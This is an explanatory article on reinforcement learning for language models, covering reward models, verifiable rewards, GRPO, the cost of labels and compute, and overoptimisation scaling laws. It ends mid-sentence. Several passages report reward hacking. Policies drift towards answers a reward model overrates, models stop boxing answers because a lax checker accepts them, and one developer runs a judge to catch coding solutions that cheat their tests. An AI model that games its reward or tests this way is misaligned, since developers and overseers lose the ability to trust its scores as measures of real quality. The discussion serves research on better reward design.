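# Large-scale reinforcement learning for language models and cheaper reward signals for specific applications

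## How rewards train a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes answers to a prompt, something outside the model scores them, and a training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually do this late in a model's development, after pretraining it on a very large body of text and, in most cases, fine-tuning it to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers, but it does need a way to score the model's answers. OpenAI used it in 2022 to make its models follow instructions, and developers now also use it to improve models at mathematics and programming.

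### The training loop

A training program draws a batch of prompts from a dataset. The language model being trained, called the policy, generates one or more complete outputs, called rollouts, for each prompt. A scorer gives each rollout a number, the reward. An optimiser then slightly changes the policy's weights, and the updated policy generates the next batch of rollouts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches. Large runs split the work between machines. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used some graphics processors only to generate rollouts and others to compute the updates.

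The update is the least obvious part. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For any token in a rollout, calculus gives the direction in which to move the weights so that this token becomes more probable in that context. The optimiser multiplies that direction by a number for how good the outcome was:

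change in weights ∝ (how good the outcome was) × (direction that makes the token more probable)

A positive number makes the token more probable next time, and a negative number makes it less probable. The scorer doesn't have to explain its score or supply a better answer, so the score can come from a person, a program or another model. The formula also implies that training can only reinforce what the policy already writes at least occasionally.

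### Scores learned from preferences

For most writing, no program can compute whether an answer is good, so developers ask people. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring them consistently out of ten, so developers usually collect preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label for which is better. (A label is one judgement, by a person or a machine, about an output or a pair of outputs.) In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), whose approach became the model for later work, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Labels are noisy even when they are collected carefully. OpenAI screened and trained its labellers, and they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

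A reward model turns such pairs into a scorer. It is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number instead of the next token. The link between that number and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If the first answer has score a and the second has score b, then

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If a reward model gives two answers scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the scores imply about a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 imply the same chance because the formula uses only the difference, so a score can only be interpreted relative to another score. A difference of 0 implies 50%, and a difference of 2 implies 88%.

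Training starts from the known labels and looks for weights whose scores make those labels probable under the formula. Lambert gives the loss for one pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the labeller's actual choice. With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second, so the second case changes the scores much more. After training on enough pairs, the reward model can score any output, including ones that no labeller has seen. This makes it useful but also risky, because the policy will drift towards whatever the reward model overrates. The point at which further training makes real quality worse is called overoptimisation.

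### Scores computed by a program

Some tasks allow a much simpler scorer. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or run tests on a piece of code, and a reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. The Allen Institute for AI popularised the approach in *Tulu 3* (2024), its account of how it trained an open family of models. It kept the existing training loop but replaced the reward model with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts covered school-level word problems, competition mathematics and instructions with testable constraints.

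The version with 8 billion weights improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a test of school-level math problems, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve.

Many pipelines use both kinds of score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI combined them to train a reasoning model that drew wide attention to verifiable rewards. Programs compared maths answers with known results and ran code against test cases. For general requests, the laboratory trained a reward model on 66,000 preference pairs labelled by another of its language models rather than by people. It used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the score rises but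 the quality it should measure does not.

Programs that check answers can also misdirect training, though in smaller ways. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on maths problems whose answers were supposed to appear inside a box. Their default checker also accepted the last number in an unboxed answer, and the models gradually stopped boxing their answers during training. A stricter checker fixed this without reducing accuracy.

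### From scores to an update

Each update should be scaled by the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than the policy usually does on that prompt. The raw reward is a poor multiplier because a reward of 1 is much more informative on a prompt that the policy almost never solves than on one it always solves. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the policy's usual reward with a second neural network, which is typically about as large as the policy and has to be trained alongside it.

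Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. The policy generates a group of rollouts for the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem and a checker scores them 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean of 0.25 leaves 0.75 for the correct attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. The optimiser applies each value to every token in that attempt, so the correct attempt gets three times the weight of each wrong one, in the opposite direction. Dividing by the standard deviation, here 0.43, gives 1.73 and −0.58. This division seems to matter little. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance whether they divided by the standard deviation within each group, divided by the standard deviation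 across the whole batch, or did not divide at all. GRPO also caps how much credit an update can gain by changing a token's probability, a safeguard taken from PPO.

If all four attempts are wrong, every score is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0. The advantages are also 0 if all four attempts are correct, since 1 − 1 = 0, or if a reward model gives all four answers 0.7. The optimiser then multiplies every direction by zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update, despite the computation used to generate it.

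This happens often. If the policy solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, four attempts all get the same score with probability p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴. That is 12.5% for a problem it solves half the time and 81% for one it solves one time in twenty, where almost all of those groups are complete failures. Larger groups help, but even sixteen attempts at the harder problem would all fail 44% of the time. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the all-wrong group as a critical weakness of verifiable rewards. The policy learns nothing from these groups, even though they come from the prompts on which it has most to learn. GRPO is still the predominant algorithm for this kind of training, according to *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026).

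### Sparse and dense rewards

GRPO in its basic form gives every token of a rollout the same advantage, which is a coarse way to assign credit. For example, a policy is given this problem: "A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils, keeps 4 pencils and divides the rest equally among 7 pupils. How many does each pupil get?" The right answer is 8. The policy writes the following solution.

| Part of the solution | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
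|---|---|---|
| 5 × 12 = 60 | none | 1 |
| 60 − 4 = 56 | none | 1 |
| 56 ÷ 7 = 9 | none | 0 |
| Whole solution, with the answer 9 | 0 | none |

A sparse reward is one score for a whole output. In this example the score is 0, so if another rollout in the group was correct, the optimiser makes every token of this solution less probable, including those in the two correct lines. Correct multiplication appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, so these unfair penalties tend to cancel out, but only over many rollouts.

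A dense reward gives separate scores to parts of an output, such as steps, claims or tokens. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for step scores. It subtracts the mean of all the step scores in the group, divides by their standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the results from its own step to the end. If the pencil solution were the only one in the group, its scores of 1, 1 and 0 would become 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. The sums would then be 0 for the multiplication in the first line, −0.71 for the subtraction in the second and −1.41 for the faulty division in the third. The subtraction is penalized even though it is correct, because it comes just before the error.

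Checking a final answer, such as comparing 9 with 8, takes one line of code, but scoring each line of the solution requires either a person or model that can follow the working, or generating a lot of extra text to estimate how promising each partial solution is.

### Drift, selection and internal states

KL divergence measures how far one model's output probabilities are from another's. For a single token, it is the sum over all possible tokens of p × log(p / q), where p is the trained policy's probability and q is the other model's. If the original model gave "yes" and "no" 50% each and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37; for two identical models it is 0. In 2022, OpenAI measured the policy's divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model and subtracted a multiple of it from the reward, to keep the policy from drifting too far by exploiting the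 reward model's errors. This penalty has become less common with verifiable rewards, and Lambert observes that many set-ups for reasoning tasks now omit it.

Best-of-N uses a reward without training the policy. The model generates N answers, the scorer ranks them, and the user sees only the top one. It is a convenient first test of a new reward, but every request needs enough compute to generate N answers.

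LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the cost of training by leaving the model's original weights fixed and training only small added matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds nearly 17 million numbers. For a matrix of that size, a typical LoRA adds two thin matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many.

A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model computes at a given layer and token. An ordinary reward model's added final layer computes the score from the hidden state at the last token of the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether a statement is true, without changing the language model. Singh and colleagues used a simple linear predictor, similar to a probe, to estimate the chance of a correct answer from the policy's hidden state at the end of a prompt, before the policy wrote anything. They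 then trained mostly on prompts with an estimate near one half, where groups of identical scores are least likely. With the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on one small model and 0.8 on another.

### Two costs, and what "application-specific" means

The loop's two large expenses are labels, which the scorer needs if no program can do the checking, and computing power, most of which goes to the loop itself rather than to building the scorer. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, training the reward model took 9 hours on 8 graphics processors (GPUs), or 72 GPU-hours, while the reinforcement learning run took 520 GPU-hours. On a larger scale, DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to about 5.3 million rollouts, each of which could run to tens of thousands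 of tokens.

Both expenses depend on the range of tasks the reward has to cover. The prompts behind OpenAI's 2022 reward model included story writing, open questions, brainstorming, chat, rewriting and summaries, and a scorer for general helpfulness has to rank answers to all of them. An application-specific reward covers one organisation's task. For example, an insurer might want a model that summarises claims, and the scorer would only have to judge those summaries. A good summary might give the date of loss, the sum claimed and the relevant clause, and add nothing that the file does not support.

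## Why general reward models need hundreds of thousands of labels

Teams that build general reward models usually train them on tens or hundreds of thousands of labels, and sometimes on millions. Those counts reflect what each team could afford to collect, so finding out how few labels would have been enough takes experiments that vary the number.

### What the published counts measure

The best-known early dataset covers a single task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues paid people to compare short summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used it to train a policy. People preferred the 1.3-billion-weight policy's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

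OpenAI's 2022 instruction-following models extended the method to many tasks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports labellers' rankings for about 33,000 prompts, which works out to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. But pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so the team had to process each prompt's pairs together. The prompt count is probably a better measure of how much the model learned from the labels.

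For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose the more helpful of two replies, or try to provoke it and choose the more harmful one. Anthropic dropped the pairs on which a worker had only the weakest preference. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives the size of the resulting dataset. Later in 2022, for *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic used more human labels for helpfulness but had a language model produce the harmlessness labels.

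*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) added a separate pre-training stage for its reward model but still needed a large hand-labelled dataset afterwards.

| Source | What the count measures | Count | Who labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Pairs of summaries | 64,832 | People |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Prompts with 4–9 ranked answers | About 33,000 | People |
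| *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, on Anthropic's first dataset | Pairs of replies | 86,000 | People |
| *Constitutional AI* | Pairs of replies | 318,127 | People 43%, a language model 57% |
| *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* | Prompts with 3 ranked answers | 150,000 | People, mostly on prompts from public datasets |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for a general reward model and estimates that each human comparison costs $2 to $5, for a total of $200,000 to $2.5 million. The guide cites no evidence for either range, so both are best read as a practitioner's rules of thumb.

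### An experiment with an artificial labeller

Human labels cost too much for anyone to repeat the same experiment at many dataset sizes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human labellers. They took a reward model with 6 billion weights from OpenAI's instruction-following work as the "gold" standard and counted whichever answer it scored higher as truly better. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside 10,000 for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 pairs. Then they optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the policy's gold score, which nobody can do in a real project.

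With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size had a loss close to 0.693 (−ln 0.5), the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and optimising against them barely raised the gold score. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger models did not need much less data to reach the threshold. Gao and colleagues noted that this contradicted other internal results at OpenAI and might be a quirk of their set-up.

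A small dataset also means fewer training updates, which could have explained the threshold. To check, the team compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000. One pass over 2,000 gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes only reduced it to 0.684 and did not improve the gold score. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold score substantially. More training on the same comparisons was therefore no substitute for new ones.

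The gold score typically rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured that distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, and found that two simple formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (α − β × log d)

α sets how quickly true reward rises, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, true reward under best-of-N peaks at d = α / 2β = 2, with a gain of 1, and falls back to its starting value by d = 4. A better reward model with β = 0.125 would peak at d = 4 with a gain of 2. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d = 2 means choosing among roughly 150 answers.

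The team chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so knowing that a value of d is safe for one method is little help in judging whether it is safe for the other. More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, but α and β did not change as regularly with dataset size as they did with model size.

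One prompt in the study was the riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, its top answer was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The reward model's top score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. Single prompts are noisy, and the gold model clearly scores some answers oddly. The experiment also does not measure the gap between a labeller's choices and what people really want.

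### Why optimising takes more labels than predicting

If a reward model is accurate except that it wildly overrates one answer in a thousand, a test on ordinary pairs would barely reveal the flaw, because only about 0.2% of pairs would contain such an answer. A best-of-4 sample would contain one 0.4% of the time, but a best-of-1,000 sample would contain at least one 63% of the time, and each time an overrated answer would win. Reinforcement learning is worse because it makes similar answers more common in the next batch.

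The reward model can only learn to correct this error if the labelled pairs include examples of it. In a random set of 2,000 pairs, about four of the 4,000 answers would be overrated in this way, which is probably too few to learn from. In 200,000 pairs there would be about 400. A team can ignore these cases if it only wants to predict which of two typical answers people prefer, but not if it optimises against the predictions.

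Some errors are less harmful. If the reward is true quality plus independent random noise, and both vary by the same amount, quality still rises, but by half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues analysed this case and concluded that such noise could not explain the falls in quality they saw. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike any in the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better among the labelled pairs, the reward model would keep rewarding length well past the point where it helped.

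This is why it helps to collect labels in rounds, with fresh answers from the current policy. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between sending out large batches for comparison and retraining on everything collected so far. Under the reinforcement learning formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the final true reward, although Gao and colleagues derived this from assumptions they did not test. Labeling informative pairs instead of random ones should further reduce the number of labels needed.

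### A slower curve, without the threshold

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). Their gold model had 70 billion weights, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N could reach with N up to 8,192.

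That peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, the plain logarithm for 99.0%, and a straight line for 57.1%. The steeply diminishing returns are therefore more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The square root of log M is 2.83 at 3,000 comparisons and 3.55 at 300,000, so if the gain were strictly proportional to it, a hundred times as many labels would produce about 25% more improvement. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the real percentage will differ.

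The theory behind the curve treats training as picking the best item from a random sample. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies, on average, no more than σ√(2 log n) above the mean, where σ is the spread, and M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers. Aouad and colleagues turned this into an upper limit on the gain:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence the policy may use, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of K and the label term determines the limit. Extra labels don't raise the limit when K is smaller, and further optimisation doesn't raise it, and risks overoptimisation, when the label term is smaller. The drift that the labels can support grows only with the logarithm of their number, so ten times as many labels would add about 2.3 to the KL divergence they support.

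The threshold of 2,000 comparisons does not reappear in these results, where the same smooth curve fits from 600 comparisons upwards. This suggests that the threshold came from the older models or the earlier set-up. However, each prompt in the new experiment supplied 300 pairs, so the set of 600 comparisons covered only two prompts and the set of 300,000 covered a thousand. Because the number of labels and the breadth of prompts rose together, their effects can't be separated. The team also did not train any policies, but used best-of-N and a calculated approximation to reinforcement learning.

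### Forty million pairs, and the few that mattered

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They kept 26 million and used them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the data.

They cleaned the data in two stages. In the first, people checked pairs with the help of search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. They then trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong and, for each mistake, took up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Language models labelled these pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced roughly a million pairs.

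The second stage used no new human labels. The best reward model so far scored the tens of millions of remaining pairs. If its scores agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair kept that label. Otherwise, language models determined the label. Another reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, filtered the pairs further.

In experiments on an early version with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the model trained on the starting data alone, whereas adding curated pairs raised scores steadily. Training on 1.8% of the curated mixture, or about 290,000 pairs, was enough for a reward model with 8 billion weights to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion, in average score across six benchmarks. This shows that hundreds of thousands of good pairs can train a better reward model than millions of poor ones. However, the 290,000 pairs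 came from a pool that the whole pipeline had already cleaned, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have collected them without the rest of that work.

Most of the benefit came from human input. In a test of the first round, filtering the pairs with language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score, and including human-labelled examples in the models' prompts added another 0.9. Human checking raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model's.

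The annotators' instructions and tools also affected the score. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it from 71.0 to 71.4, which could be chance. With notes on the task and on what a good answer needed, they reached 72.1, and with the full protocol, which included search tools, they reached 74.2. A small organisation can copy this protocol cheaply.

### What the labels cost

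Liu and colleagues estimate that each human-checked pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At those prices, paying people to label all 290,000 pairs would cost $29,000 to $203,000. Skywork paid for fewer human labels than that because language models labelled most of this set.

According to the paper's appendix, the whole team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months. That comes to between 78,000 and 117,000 annotations, or about $8,000 to $82,000. The appendix also lists "fewer than 500K" fully human-verified pairs, which is consistent with this estimate but a very loose upper limit. The weekly figure can't be per annotator, because the project had nearly 20 at most, and even ten working at that rate would have produced at least 780,000 annotations, well above that limit. The true cost was somewhat higher than the payments, because some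 of the paper's authors labelled pairs for free.

The appendix also includes a sample budget of $50,000, which is too low. It spends half on 50,000 human labels and half on 500,000 machine labels, but also includes several million automatically filtered pairs, which at a cent each would cost tens of thousands of dollars more.

Specialist labels cost even more. If a claims expert costs $60 an hour and takes five minutes to label a pair, each label costs $5. At that rate, 290,000 labels would cost $1.45 million, while 2,000 would cost $10,000.

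### What changes when the task is narrow

Of the reasons general reward models need so many labels, the breadth of tasks they cover shrinks most when a model serves only one application. Summarisation made up 4.2% of the customer prompts behind OpenAI's 2022 reward model. If that share held across all 33,000 prompts, about 1,400 of them concerned summaries. The model presumably also learned something about summaries from the other prompts, so 1,400 may understate what the task needs, but it is much closer than 33,000 to what a small team could label.

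The formula from Aouad and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Its upper limit depends on labels only through p × M, where p is the share of comparisons relevant to each prompt and M is the total number of comparisons. If 1% of 300,000 comparisons are relevant to each prompt, they affect the limit as much as 3,000 that are all relevant. However, nobody has measured p for a real task, and the team describes it as a stylised quantity.

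There is some direct evidence that a few thousand labels can be enough. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project that learned from human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. People preferred its policy to one trained on a standard measure of word overlap, though that is a weak baseline. In *CDRRM* (2026), a judge that received explicit written criteria for each comparison improved between 1,000 and 3,000 training samples and then levelled off, even with 20,000. The criteria seem to have reduced the need for extra labels.

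Labellers do not necessarily agree more on narrower tasks. Stiennon and colleagues compared very short summaries, which is a very narrow task, yet the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. OpenAI's labellers agreed at the same rate on a far broader mix of prompts. Clear criteria seem more likely to reduce disagreement than narrowness alone. In Skywork's data, people working without language-model tools matched the final verified labels 81% of the time on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Whether a claims summary gives the correct date of loss is a highly objective question.

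Disagreement between labellers is also too small a problem to explain the huge datasets. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better answer with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 73% agreement implies that q is about 0.84. By a standard approximation, random errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1 / (2q − 1)², which is about 2.2 here. Raising agreement to 90% would reduce that factor to 1.25. Consistent differences in taste are harder to deal with, because more labels from the same people won't average them out.

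Optimisation pressure remains a problem even in a single domain. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained judges for creative writing on about 21,800 pairs of stories labelled by a larger gold model. One judge with 4 billion weights, which reasoned in writing before each verdict, agreed with the gold model on 60.0% of test pairs before training and 83.2% after. The gold rating of a policy trained against the trained judge rose to 803, then fell to 501. By then, a policy trained against the same judge without that training had reached 542.

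Judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first were less accurate on the fixed test pairs, but they produced better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so the written reasoning may not be what made the other policies worse. Either way, more than 20,000 labels in one domain and good test accuracy did not prevent overoptimisation.

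A team with few labels can still choose how hard to optimise. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only about 1.8, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the policy drifted but did not improve the true reward at a given distance. Knowing when to stop is hard because the reward model's score usually keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. The team therefore has to use some of its labels to check the policy's new answers during training.

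## Where the computing power goes

Labels pay for the scorer, but most of the computing power in a large run goes into generating the text that it scores.

### One training step

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. In their standard set-up, each step starts with 48 prompts, and the policy writes 16 rollouts for each, 768 in all. A sequence can hold up to 16,384 tokens: 2,048 for the prompt, 12,288 for the model's reasoning and 2,048 for its solution. One step can therefore generate about 11 million tokens to make one small change to the weights. The longest run took 7,400 steps with larger batches, so it produced more than the 5.7 million rollouts that the standard batch size would give.

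Generation is slow because the policy has to finish each token before it can start the next. A rollout of 14,000 tokens takes 14,000 passes through the model, one after another. The trainer already has all the tokens, so it can process them in parallel. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, uses the approximation that training on a token takes six operations per weight. Generating a token takes only about two, but a graphics processor that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time fetching weights from memory instead of calculating, so generation takes longer than its operation count suggests.

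The share of each training step spent generating answers depends on their length. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, reviewed earlier studies of runs in which the update waits for every rollout to finish. In those studies, generation took between 70% and more than 90% of the time per step. In the paper's own tests, it took 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with longer reasoning. Scoring, updating the weights and copying the new weights to the generating machines took up the rest.

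Waiting for every rollout to finish before training wastes computing power because a few rollouts take much longer than the others. Reflection trained Beam, an open-weight model, mainly for coding and other tasks with many steps. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour, and in about one training step in five, at least one rollout took more than six hours. Large runs therefore generate and train at the same time, and send new weights to the generating machines while rollouts are still in progress. As a result, Beam's trainer used tokens generated, on average, five policy versions earlier. Khatri and colleagues found that overlapping generation and training reached a similar final pass rate with less computing power.

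Generation still needs most of the machines. Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs to generate rollouts for every GPU that trained on them. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data and that generation used about five times as much computing power as training. For the version with 7 billion weights, seven machines generated rollouts and two trained. The two training machines were idle about three-quarters of the time, so the paper puts the ratio of computing power used for generation to that used for training at about 14 to 1.

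Scoring by program can also take a lot of computing power. Beam's coding tasks required the policy to run commands in isolated test environments, which Reflection spread over more than 20 clusters of machines. A separate judge model then looked for signs of cheating in solutions that had passed their tests.

### How much a rollout teaches

For all that text, the scorer returns very little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, a right-or-wrong score carries on average

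information per rollout = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail score carries an average of 1 bit of information when the chance of success is 0.5, 0.29 bits when it is 0.05 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.01. A rollout of 14,000 tokens is 70 times as long as one of 200 tokens, but its score carries no more information if the chance of success is the same.

The 768 scores from one standard training step in Khatri and colleagues' work contain at most 768 bits, or 96 bytes, about the size of a short sentence. The right-or-wrong scores from DeepSeek-AI's whole R1-Zero run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours according to Khatri and colleagues, would fit in about 660 kilobytes. An example answer gives the model a correct token at every position. If each token carried half a bit on average (an invented figure), a 14,000-token example would contain 7,000 bits.

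This explains why long rollouts are an inefficient way to learn, but the number of bits doesn't measure how useful each one is. Many of the 7,000 bits in the example concern wording, while a single bit about which approach works can change thousands of tokens in later answers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort solutions to 240 questions by strategy. After reinforcement learning, the average number of strategies that a model with 14 billion weights used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 87% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had appeared among the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. Choosing among three strategies takes less than two bits. If much of the training consists of such choices, a small amount of information can have a large effect, which may also help explain why LoRA can work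 well with so few trainable numbers.

The one-bit limit applies only to right-or-wrong scores. A ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits, although noise in the scores reduces this, and scoring individual steps can provide more information. Long rollouts can also be worth the extra computing power if they let the policy solve problems that it could not solve with fewer tokens. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on generated text from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the policy improved more slowly at first but eventually did better.

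In practice, the policy may learn much less than one bit, because the score doesn't show which tokens were responsible. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes this problem in rollouts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the policy tries to use a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore used a copy of the model with a hint in its prompt as a teacher, which gave separate feedback at the point of the mistake.

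### Predicting a long run from a short one

When each step costs this much, trying out different methods at full scale is very expensive. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out whether short runs can predict long ones. They set aside 1,000 of about 53,000 maths problems and tested the policy on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the average pass rate:

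pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^exponent)

The ceiling is the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. The midpoint is the amount of compute that produces half of the total gain, and the exponent sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint. In an invented example, recipe A has a start of 0.2, a ceiling of 0.6, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours. Recipe B has the same start and exponent, but a ceiling of 0.5 and a midpoint of 500 GPU-hours.

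| GPU-hours | Pass rate, recipe A | Pass rate, recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 20,000 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 200,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Recipe B is ahead until 4,000 GPU-hours, where the curves cross. A team planning a run of 20,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe if it compared the two at 2,000. Khatri and colleagues saw the same pattern with real methods. For instance, small batches performed better early in training, but larger batches overtook them.

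A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely matched the results up to 100,000. The scaling law also held for a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. That model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so a better starting model can greatly reduce the training needed. Three repeats of the same run gave a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

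The fits generally leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including the earliest results made them less stable. That is nearly three times the 520 GPU-hours used for the entire reinforcement learning run of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Many small projects would finish before producing any data they could use to fit this curve.

### What moves the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one choice at a time in a basic recipe and found that some changes had large effects on the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The machines that generate text use different software from the machines that train on it, so the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Higher precision reduces that mismatch. Replacing the formula that turns advantages into updates also raised the ceiling considerably, as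 did larger batches, longer outputs and a larger model.

Other choices mainly changed how quickly the policy approached the ceiling. These include whether generation overlaps with training, how advantages are scaled, and how losses are averaged across tokens. However, the distinction between choices that affect speed and those that affect the ceiling is not sharp. The paper's summary lists the selection of training problems as affecting only speed, but in the paper's own comparison, permanently dropping problems that the policy solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling.

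The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. With the other choices in place, most reversals barely changed the ceiling, and even the choice of update formula mainly affected speed. A weakness that holds back a basic recipe may therefore matter little once other parts of the recipe compensate for it, so copying a single improvement from a paper may not produce the published gain.

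In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek-AI assumed that renting an H800 graphics processor costs $2 an hour. At that rate, Khatri and colleagues' longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, would cost $200,000, each of their 16,000-GPU-hour comparisons $32,000, and the whole study more than $800,000. The real cost was probably higher because they used newer and more powerful GB200 processors.

### A straight line or a curve

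Some developers use a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score:

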